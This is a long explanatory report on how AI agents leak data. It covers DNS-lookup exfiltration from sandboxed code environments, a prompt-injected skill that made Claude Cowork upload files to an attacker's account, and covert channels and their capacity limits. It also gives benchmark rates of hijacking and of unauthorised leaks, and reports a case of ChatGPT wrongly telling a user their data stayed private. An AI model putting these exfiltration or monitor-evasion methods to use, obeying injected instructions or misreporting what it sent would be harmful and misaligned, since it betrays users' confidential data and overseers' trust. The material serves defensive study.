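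Most web traffic is encrypted, which limits what the proxy can check. The program gives the proxy the name of a host, then encrypts everything it exchanges with that host. The proxy can see the host name, the timing and roughly how much data passes, but not which page the program requests, what it uploads or whose account receives the upload.

Anthropic says in its documentation that Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, says its filter for agents doesn't inspect content either. Both companies warn that permitting a broad domain such as github.com may let data out, since anyone can have an account there. They also mention domain fronting, in which a connection is labeled with a permitted site's name but the encrypted request inside it is for another site on the same hosting network.

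An allowlist also has no effect on traffic that doesn't pass through it. Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, the agent's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, and tools connected through local Model Context Protocol servers run with the user's full access. To put all of these inside one boundary, a developer has to run Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports that web search and web fetching also bypass the network controls in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

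### How can a name lookup carry data out?

Before a computer can connect to example.com, it has to look up the site's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The computer sends the name to a resolver, a server usually run by an internet provider or cloud company. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it queries the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner chooses that server and can run it themselves.

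The owner of example.com controls every name that ends in .example.com, such as shop.example.com. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore get an agent to look up a name that starts with a stolen password and ends in the attacker's domain. The resolver passes the full name to the attacker's server, which records it. This resembles hiding data in the address of a link or image, but the agent never has to connect to the attacker's site.

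A firewall can block every direct connection from the sandbox to the outside world and still let data leak through DNS. If the sandbox can use a DNS resolver, it can put data in a lookup for the attacker's domain, and the resolver will pass that lookup to the attacker's server. The attacker can also send instructions back, disguised as IP addresses in the answers.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code that AI agents write, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It launched in August 2025, according to The Hacker News. Customers could give the code full internet access, connect it to their own private network, or choose a Sandbox mode that AWS advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in Sandbox mode could still look up any public domain name.

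In BeyondTrust's first test, a web request from the sandbox appeared to fail, as intended, but the DNS lookup still reached the researchers' server. A security check that tested only whether connections failed would have passed the sandbox. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, so BeyondTrust built a two-way channel out of DNS lookups. A prompt injection in a spreadsheet made the agent start the channel, and the researchers used it to copy files from a test account, including mock customer records and credentials.

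How much an attacker could have taken from a real customer depended on what the customer let the code read. The default permissions in AWS's starter kit covered every file in the account's S3 storage and every secret in its password store. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks that found the same flaw, says customers often gave these sandboxes broad permissions because they trusted the promise of isolation.

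| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the flaw to AWS |
| November 1, 2025 | AWS deployed a first fix |
| November 17, 2025 | AWS told BeyondTrust it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors"; Unit 42 reported the flaw separately |
| December 23, 2025 | AWS decided to change its documentation instead of fixing the flaw |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
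| April 15, 2026 | AWS blocked the channel; BeyondTrust's post, updated on April 22, confirms this |

Reports from March that AWS would not fix the flaw, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, are out of date.

AWS said at the time that the service was operating as expected, and that name lookups were on because Sandbox mode lets code use S3. The later fix weakens that explanation. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* found that the sandbox now looks up only names belonging to S3, so access to S3 had never required lookups for the whole internet. Still, the withdrawn fix suggests that the change was harder to make than it sounds.

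In its revised documentation, *Resource management*, AWS promises only "limited external network access". AWS also offers customers an automated check for private networking, described in *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, and both Sandbox mode and public mode fail it.

### ChatGPT's code environment

OpenAI made the same mistake. ChatGPT can run Python code in an environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access, but DNS lookups still worked. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a malicious prompt could use these lookups to send out summaries of a conversation. A user might paste in such a prompt after seeing it shared online as a productivity tip, or an attacker could build it into a custom version of ChatGPT.

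Check Point demonstrated this with a custom assistant that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. ChatGPT interpreted the results normally, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't.

ChatGPT normally requires the user's approval before a custom assistant sends data to another company. It skipped that step here because, according to Check Point, the model treated the code environment as unable to send data out. A model's statement that data stayed private is therefore unreliable if the sandbox has a route out that the model doesn't account for.

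OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the problem internally. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, and Check Point published its findings on March 30. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously, though a user would have seen no sign of an attack in the chat.

### Errors in the software around the list

An allowlist can also fail when two components parse the same host name differently, so the proxy approves a permitted site but the connection goes somewhere else. SecurityWeek reports that Guan, who carried out the GitHub demonstration, found a flaw of this kind in Claude Code's sandbox and says Anthropic has patched it. Another researcher had found that the sandbox allowed all outbound traffic when given a setting meant to block it all. Anthropic fixed that flaw on November 26, 2025.

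Some software bypasses its proxy or sandbox when something goes wrong. A company can require Anthropic's desktop app to use the company's proxy. If that proxy is unreachable, requests fail, which is inconvenient but safe. But Anthropic warns that if the company supplies the proxy settings in a script that the app can't download, the app connects directly. Claude Code has a similar default. If its sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required package is missing, it runs commands without the sandbox unless the user or company has configured it to stop instead.

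### Claude Cowork and the attacker's own account

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user selects. When it launched in January 2026, its allowlist blocked most of the internet but permitted Anthropic's programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to Claude. Cowork needs this connection to work.

The same interface also lets customers upload files to their Anthropic accounts. On January 14, two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could exploit this. In the test, a user connected a folder of confidential property files and added a skill found online. The skill contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload a file to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked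 the user for approval.

The proxy let the request through because it was going to Anthropic's address, which was on the list. It didn't check whose key the request carried. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the same route worked in a separate test with the larger Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injections better.

Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the flaw. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic said it would update the virtual machine after PromptArmor's disclosure.

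Anthropic has since fixed this, but its account of the incident gives no date for the fix. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, now intercepts traffic to the company's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine for that session. Anthropic put this check on the user's computer because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Because the check runs inside the virtual machine, an attacker who took full control of that machine might be able to bypass it.

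Anthropic now recommends thinking of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits everything a program can do there, including things the person who wrote the list never considered. A company's security team may also have trouble spotting misuse, because monitoring software on the user's computer can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine and administrators can retrieve event logs only afterwards.

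AgentCore had the same weakness as Cowork. After AWS closed the lookup channel, Sonrai found that Sandbox mode let code read and write S3 storage belonging to anyone who granted access, including an attacker. Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS documents S3 access as a feature, but it has much the same effect for a customer who wants to keep data in.

An allowlist can also include a service built to receive data from anyone. In November 2025 Willison described a PromptArmor attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The default allowlist for Antigravity's browser included a site where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it. Google's page for security researchers already listed data theft through the browser as a known issue it was working to fix.

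### Restricting name lookups

The most direct fix for the lookup problem is to let only the proxy look up names. A program inside the sandbox sends the proxy a name, and the proxy checks it against the allowlist before looking it up. A name that ends in an attacker's domain then never reaches the attacker's server. However, programs that do their own lookups or ignore proxy settings stop working.

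If the sandbox needs its own resolver, the owner can restrict which domain names it looks up. Unit 42 notes that AWS customers can do this with a DNS firewall if they connect AgentCore to their private network. A firewall that blocks only known malicious domains is a weak defence, because an attacker can register a new domain for a few dollars. Permitting only known names is safer, but someone has to maintain that list too.

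The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets agents use the cluster's name server. An operator who copies this design should check whether that server forwards lookups for arbitrary names. If it does, agents have the same kind of channel that BeyondTrust found, despite the strict list of destinations.

### Rules for each program and path

An owner can make the list more specific. NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026) describes OpenShell, a sandbox that pairs each destination with the programs that may contact it. The developer could, for example, let Git contact GitHub and refuse the same connection to every other program. This stops a malicious test script from contacting GitHub directly, but it doesn't stop the agent from using Git to copy files into a stranger's project. A permission for the Python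 interpreter is broad because it covers every Python script.

Rules can also specify the path (the part of a web address after the host name) and the type of request. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that checks both. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a simpler version in OpenAI's Codex, where a "limited" mode permits only requests meant for reading, whatever the domain. Limiting requests to reading blocks ordinary file uploads, along with legitimate work such as posting a code review, but an agent can still put a secret in the address of a page it asks to read.

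More specific rules need more upkeep, because websites reorganise their pages and projects start using new packages. To reduce this work, the proxy in *Avalon-M1* lets owners use ready-made rules for common package sources and log what it would block without blocking it. When the proxy refuses a request, it gives the reason immediately, so the program fails at once instead of waiting for a reply. The environment can also have broader access during setup and switch to stricter rules before the agent's first command. This would let the developer download the software that the tests need and then close the connection before the agent reads the stranger's comment.

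Even a package source can offer more than the owner intended. *Avalon-M1* mentions a set of Go programming tasks where the public package server would supply later versions of the project the agent was working on, which might include the finished solution. Here the unwanted material comes in rather than going out, but the cause is the same as in Cowork.

### Reading encrypted traffic

A proxy can apply rules about paths only if it can read the request, so it decrypts the program's traffic, checks it and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. The program receives the proxy's certificate, a digital proof of identity, instead of the website's. An eavesdropper might try to intercept the connection the same way, so programs reject the proxy's certificate unless somebody has configured them to trust it. *The Upstream Proxy*, by oldeucryptoboi, gives Python and the download tool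 curl as examples of programs that need this configuration. Some applications accept only their own vendor's certificate, so the owner has to exempt them from inspection or do without them.

The proxy also reduces privacy, because whoever runs it can read passwords, private messages and anything else the agent sends. If the proxy logs full requests, those secrets can also leak from the log. A developer who runs the proxy on their own computer may not mind, but employees whose agents handle their medical appointments probably would.

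Inspection also can't recognise every secret. If an agent paraphrases or encrypts a confidential document before uploading it, the proxy will find nothing that matches the original. The proxy can still enforce rules about where the upload goes and which account receives it.

### Binding a destination to one account

The Cowork fix directly addresses the failure by tying a destination to one account. Anthropic could do this because it runs the service, issues the tokens and controls the proxy. To apply the same rule to another company's service, the agent's owner has to know how that service identifies accounts, and the proxy usually has to decrypt traffic to check which account is being used. The rule can also block legitimate work, such as delivering files to a client's account.

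AWS faces this problem with S3. It doesn't know which storage each customer's code needs, and Sonrai notes that restricting access now could break work that depends on it. Customers can restrict access themselves by connecting AgentCore to their private network and listing the permitted storage. This takes more effort than choosing Sandbox mode, because they have to configure the network and update the list whenever a project needs new storage.

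Limiting an agent to the right account doesn't stop it from publishing data there. At the manufacturer in Glow's report, a rule limiting agents to the developer's personal GitHub account would have allowed the upload. A rule limiting them to the company account would have made the images easier for the company's security team to find, but an agent allowed to create public projects could still have published them.

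## How little capacity does a covert channel need, and can every channel be closed?

An agent that can't upload a file may still be able to change something an outsider can observe, such as the delay before its next web request. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a path that carries information but wasn't meant for communication. Covert channels are often slow, but stealing a password takes very little data.

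### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who has to give private data to a program that somebody else wrote. Confining the program means preventing it from passing the data to anyone except the customer, including the program's owner. The customer can point to a wrong result and complain, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

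Lampson sorted the ways out into three classes:

- Storage, such as a file that the program can write and its owner can read later.
- Legitimate channels, which have to carry some information out. The owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, for example, and the program could hide data in the amount.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for information at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

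Many agent leaks fit the first two classes, storage channels and legitimate channels. In Costello's test of ServiceNow, the support ticket was a storage channel. A web search is a legitimate channel because the search company has to receive the query.

To deal with leaks through the bill, Lampson proposed that the customer calculate it and the owner accept or refuse it, as companies already did with purchase orders. For covert channels, the operating system would have to make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern the customer had chosen, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. He considered this straightforward in principle but possibly expensive. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much a channel can carry, which would be less expensive.

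He was less confident about finding the channels. He doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and his own list contained only the kinds he could think of.

### Storage channels, timing channels and the 1985 limits

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985), uses "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did, to include some uses of storage. In a covert storage channel, one program changes something stored and another reads it, against the system's security policy. In a covert timing channel, one program's use of the computer changes how quickly another gets a response.

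*Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, about an operating system that many users shared, describes a simple storage channel. One program fills a table that the whole system uses, and another checks whether the table is full. Even if the second program has no right to read the first one's files, it can receive data this way, with "full" standing for 1 and "not full" for 0. In a simple timing channel, one program keeps the processor busy to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0, and another program reads the bits by measuring how long its own work takes.

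Both examples would work even in software without bugs, because the table has to have a maximum size and a busy processor has less time for other work. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so ordinary bug-fixing won't remove them.

The Defense Department therefore set guidelines for channel speed. It called a channel above 100 bits a second "high" bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate and a system that leaked data that fast could hardly count as secure. It considered channels below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings, since removing them could make the system much slower for legitimate users. It also wanted systems to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

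### How long does a key take to leak?

These limits protect a long document much better than a key. Many modern keys, including a common type of SSH key, consist of 256 random bits. At 1 bit a second, the highest rate the Defense Department found acceptable, such a key leaks in 256 seconds.

| Speed of the channel | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a one-gigabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit a day | 256 days | 22 million years |
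| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 250 years |
| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 bits per name lookup | 1 lookup | 8 million lookups |

The last row concerns the name lookups that carried data out of AgentCore and ChatGPT's code environment. *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987) limits each part of a name, between the dots, to 63 characters and the whole name to 255. The recommended characters are letters, digits and the hyphen, which makes 37 because case is ignored. A sender who uses 32 of them can encode 5 bits per character (2⁵ = 32). A 256-bit key takes 52 characters, so it fits in one part of one name. A full name can hold at least 200 characters of data besides the attacker's own domain, or about 1,000 bits.

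Personal data can be even smaller. The American version of the standard list of diagnoses has over 70,000 codes, but 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. If the outsider already knows whose record it is, a channel that carries 1 bit a second can reveal the diagnosis in 17 seconds.

### What can a volume alarm catch?

A company that monitors its DNS lookups has a good chance of noticing a gigabyte leaking through them. *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) examines a day in 2011 when 9,400 machines at a US national laboratory made 35 million lookups, an average of about 3,700 each. A machine making 8 million lookups to leak a gigabyte would stand out, but one extra lookup would not, even with a long and meaningless name, because 76,523 of that day's lookups had names with at least 100 characters before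 the registered domain. Some of these long names came from ordinary products such as Spotify and a backup service.

Paxson and colleagues therefore measured how much information the lookups could contain, instead of trying to recognise suspicious names. Their software takes all the lookups that one machine makes for one domain and compresses the names, the record types and the timing. Because the originals can be rebuilt from the compressed files, the total size of those files is an upper limit on the information the lookups carried, however the sender hid it. If that size exceeds a threshold, an analyst investigates.

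The researchers tried the method on 230 billion lookups and found 59 confirmed cases of hidden communication. In the company and laboratory data that showed individual machines, analysts using a threshold of 4 kilobytes a day would have only one or two cases a week to investigate. That threshold still allows 32,000 bits a day to leak, enough for 125 keys of 256 bits. An attacker who spreads the data over several domains or machines can leak that much through each, and the researchers left such attacks outside their basic threat model.

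Lowering the threshold would produce more false alarms and still miss a patient attacker. Paxson and colleagues give the example of a machine that looks up one of two ordinary names each day, one for 0 and the other for 1. Nobody could tell from a single lookup that it was part of a message.

Rate limits and volume alarms help protect customer databases and video archives, but they do little to protect the credentials that open them, which are short enough to leak through a slow channel. A thief who gets a database password this way can log in from elsewhere and download the database at full speed, if the database accepts outside connections.

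A limit on leakage protects a key if it caps the total that can leak while the key is valid. Suppose a channel carries 1 bit a second and the owner replaces a 256-bit key every minute. The attacker gets at most 60 bits of each key, and guessing the other 196 is infeasible. If the key stayed valid for a year, the same channel could carry over 31 million bits, far more than the whole key.

### Can a channel with zero capacity leak?

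Engineers usually describe a channel by its capacity, the highest average rate at which it can reliably carry information in the long run. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show how this average can mislead. They imagine a channel that takes 1 unit of time to carry the first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on, doubling each time. After *n* bits, the sender has used 2ⁿ − 1 units of time, so the average rate is

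n / (2ⁿ − 1)

This falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet the first 4 bits arrive without error in 15 units of time. A 256-bit key would never get through, but the answer to a yes-or-no question would arrive almost at once. Another of their imaginary channels carries 100 bits without error in the first unit of time and only noise afterwards, so its capacity is also zero.

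Moskowitz and Kang propose adding a "small message criterion". The owner specifies the length of the message they are worried about, how quickly it could leak and how accurately it would have to arrive to do damage. For a key, these might be 256 bits, an hour and near-perfect accuracy, because a key with many wrong bits does not work. A rumour about a merger could do damage even if the recipient were only 80% sure of it.

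Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, takes this further for AI agents. An ordinary program that leaks 1 bit of a loan applicant's file does not select that bit for the harm it could do. A capable agent may be able to work out which fact would do the most harm, such as whether the applicant is likely to default, and use the bit to reveal it. The recipient has to know which question the bit answers, but Schroeder de Witt suggests that two capable agents could settle on the same question without discussing it, because they share enough knowledge of the world to see which one matters.

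He concludes that limiting leaked bits limits harm only if the sender cannot choose strategically, the sender and recipient have no way to settle on a damaging question, or the limit is smaller than the number of bits needed to answer the most damaging question. A total limit of 10 bits is small enough for a random key, but no limit above zero is small enough for a yes-or-no secret.

The argument is theoretical, and Schroeder de Witt did not test how often agents would coordinate this way. But a prompt injection makes the coordination easy, because the attacker can write the question into the instructions. In the ZombieAgent attack, the attacker likewise used the malicious email to tell ChatGPT which web address stood for which letter.

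### Why does pattern matching miss a reworded secret?

Many companies scan outgoing messages for text that looks like a secret. This works well for an AWS access key or a card number, because both have a recognisable format and a careless agent usually copies them exactly, but it works badly for a diagnosis or a business plan. A hospital filter that looks for "breast cancer" will miss a message saying that a patient "starts chemotherapy after her mastectomy". An agent may write this without trying to evade the filter, since rewording and summarising are much of what people use language models for.

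A random key can't be summarised, because a thief needs every bit. But a hijacked agent can hide data in a message that reads normally to a person, as Metere (2026) points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*.

Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, proposes software that rewrites outgoing messages as well as scanning them. It standardizes spacing and other details that a sender could use as a code, and it can have a second language model rephrase the whole message. It also sets a limit on hidden bits for each destination and delays or blocks suspicious messages once that limit is reached. In Metere's tests with 15 ways of hiding data in text, images and sound, no measurable information got through except on one image channel, which the software could limit but not close without ruining the picture. The result covers only the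 methods Metere tested, and an attacker might find another.

Rephrasing also has to preserve a message's meaning if the message is to remain useful. It can destroy a key hidden in the choice of words, but the sentence about chemotherapy will still disclose the diagnosis when reworded. A second model that checks whether a message reveals something confidential might catch that sentence. It would have more trouble with a harmless-looking reply whose meaning the attacker had arranged beforehand, such as "Thanks, Tuesday works" for yes and "Thanks, Wednesday works" for no.

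### What would it mean to close every channel?

One way to close every channel is for the agent to share nothing with outsiders. Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program, including the operating system. He called it "quite impractical". An agent on its own computer with no network connection comes close to total isolation, but somebody will want to use its results, and those can carry data to whoever receives them.

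A less demanding goal than closing every channel is to prove a limit on how much can leak. Even a very strict system usually can't reduce that limit to zero. Metere notes that an agent can always leak 1 bit by choosing whether to send a message. Removing that bit would mean sending a message of the same length on a fixed schedule, even when there was nothing to say.

The work a system must do can rise steeply as it reduces leakage. Moskowitz and Kang describe a shared database in which 15 users must all agree to each change. One of them can send a secret bit by agreeing or refusing. The database can blur this signal by adding random refusals, but then legitimate changes fail too. If each user refuses with probability *p*, a change needs an average of 1/(1 − *p*)¹⁵ attempts. That is about 5 attempts when *p* is 10%, and about 211 when it is 30%. For a different channel, they describe a less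 burdensome device, a buffer that adds random delays based on recent response times. They claim only that it makes small leaks difficult.

Moskowitz and Kang believe that covert channels can never be completely eliminated from practical high-security systems. Their examples of security conflicting with reliability and speed make this plausible but don't prove it. Lampson was more hopeful, arguing that an operating system could in principle block every channel on its list. Under either view, completing the list remains a problem, because a proof covers only the channels on it. CaMeL, a design that controls where an agent's data may flow, offers strong guarantees, but side channels, such as the timing or number of an agent's requests, remain an acknowledged limitation.

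A proven limit can still be useful when the secret is long. Suppose the agent that reviews the stranger's pull request has no network connection, and the surrounding software passes on only "accept" or "reject", always after exactly one hour. If no other channel is open, the stranger learns at most 1 bit from each review and would need at least 256 reviews to be sure of obtaining the SSH key. The developer would probably block them before then. But one review would be enough to find out whether the developer's private files mention a particular customer.

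## How often do agents leak data in tests and in use?

Whether the stranger's pull request succeeds depends on the model, the defences around it and how many times the stranger can try. Researchers estimate how often such attacks succeed by attacking agents themselves. They also run tests without an attacker to see how often agents disclose too much during ordinary office work. Incident reports can show that leaks also happen in real use, but they are little help in estimating how often.

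### AgentDojo

Many prompt injection results come from AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. The original version has 97 tasks, such as paying a bill. To test an agent, the software hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent has to read. The instruction might be to find a security code in the user's inbox and send it to an outside address. Combining the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases, and later versions have more.

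AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how many attacks achieve their goal. The task scores matter because an agent that refused every task would never leak data. The software checks the simulated inbox or bank account afterwards, so the scoring doesn't rely on another model.

The attack success rate includes attacks aimed at payments or deletions, so it is not a leak rate. It also depends on the attack. In the AgentDojo runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, 47 of 949 attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about 5%) succeeded. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute (2025) tested an agent based on the slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, while the strongest new attack the institute developed succeeded in 81%. A low success rate for AgentDojo's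 standard attacks therefore doesn't mean that an agent would resist an attacker who had studied it.

### Results for the newest models

Developers now often report results on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company that pays members of the public to break AI models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, the company has held 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Its benchmark for indirect prompt injection reuses attacks from these competitions. The attackers' goals include stealing data, but also destroying it, taking over systems and making unauthorised payments.

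The table shows how often an attacker with up to 15 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once. The figures come from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains OpenAI's.

| Model | Who published the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
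|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 5.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic, July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | 27.0% |

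GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because the two companies published different results for it. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from competitions in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic may have used a different selection or different settings. Results for the same model can differ by seven percentage points, so the table is not precise enough to conclude that Opus 5 is exactly four times as resistant as Astra. Comparisons within one company's tests are more reliable, and they show that Astra was much harder to hijack than Sol and that Opus 5 was harder to hijack than Opus 4.8.

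OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. It also ran its own tests, in which the share of indirect attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell only to about a third of Sol's. The two tests count success differently, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks like those of GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in its internal tests, and a model will probably do best against the kind of attack it was trained on.

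### Why can a 4.7% success rate become 63%?

Most of these rates look low for a single attempt. Opus 5 let through 0.2% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 let through 0.5%. But attackers can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on the older Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

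Assuming that each attempt has an independent 4.7% chance of success gives a figure that is roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100. The table compares this assumption with another, in which half the scenarios are immune and an attacker has a 9.4% chance per attempt in the rest, so the average for one attempt is still 4.7%.

| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Same chance in every scenario | Half the scenarios immune |
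|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 31.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 50.0% |

The last column is only an illustration, but it fits the reported figures better. It suggests that an average can combine situations where an attacker almost never succeeds with others where a patient attacker almost always does. A developer whose agent does one particular job needs to know which kind applies, and the average doesn't show this.

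Which rate matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one company's source code can send that company many messages, so the rate over many attempts is more relevant. A criminal who emails 10,000 people once each cares about the rate for a single attempt. At 0.2%, that criminal would still hijack about 20 agents, assuming all 10,000 people have an agent that reads the email.

### How much of the protection comes from the model?

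A model's vulnerability can depend on the product it is used in. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

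Anthropic's browser agents became more resistant to attacks during the year, but much of the improvement depended on safeguards in the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without these safeguards and 0.5% with them. With the safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attacks succeeded in the 129 test environments.

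Anthropic reports no successful attacks on its Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic says that the model's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 in agentic work were in resisting prompt injection. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 may not get the same protection.

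Success rates can also be misleading when a test allows many attempts. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported a success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. These rates are shares of all the attacks the model encountered, so the chance of a break-in within 100 attempts is much higher than 1.4%.

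### Independent tests of other developers' models

Developers choose which of their results to publish, so outside tests are a useful check. Gray Swan's tracker covers models from many companies, including some that publish little about prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. At the other extreme, the rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

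Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable in these tests. A hospital or law firm that runs its own model avoids sending records to an AI company, but a stranger's email may then be far more likely to hijack its agent.

Gray Swan is only partly independent of the developers. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also tests models for OpenAI and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped write Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a paper about one of Gray Swan's competitions. However, the tracker puts an Nvidia model in last place, which one wouldn't expect if Gray Swan were protecting its partner.

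PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. Data theft is one of the attackers' goals. PromptArmor claims that this is the only known benchmark in which an attack on Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. Gray Swan's result of 2.5% for the same model contradicts this, unless PromptArmor made the claim before that result came out.

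### How often do agents leak without an attacker?

Astra's system card also covers tests that don't involve prompt injection. OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and files that were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely.

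OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the version with the policy by default.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
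| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall rate of misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra's overall rate is lower than its data exfiltration rate, so OpenAI presumably calculated each category's rate only over tasks where that failure was possible.

Astra never took a destructive action in these tests. With the policy in place, its most common failure was leaking data, which, unlike some destructive actions, cannot be repaired from a backup. The difference between 4.3% and 4.5% is too small to conclude that the policy made Astra's leaks more common, but there is no sign that it reduced them.

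The policy reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but its data leaks by less than two-fifths. This may be because an agent can easily tell when it is about to buy something, but may not notice that page 9 of a report contains a salary the recipient shouldn't see. If it doesn't notice, it has no reason to stop and ask.

These percentages don't describe normal office work, because OpenAI selected situations that were likely to cause trouble. They are most useful for comparing models.

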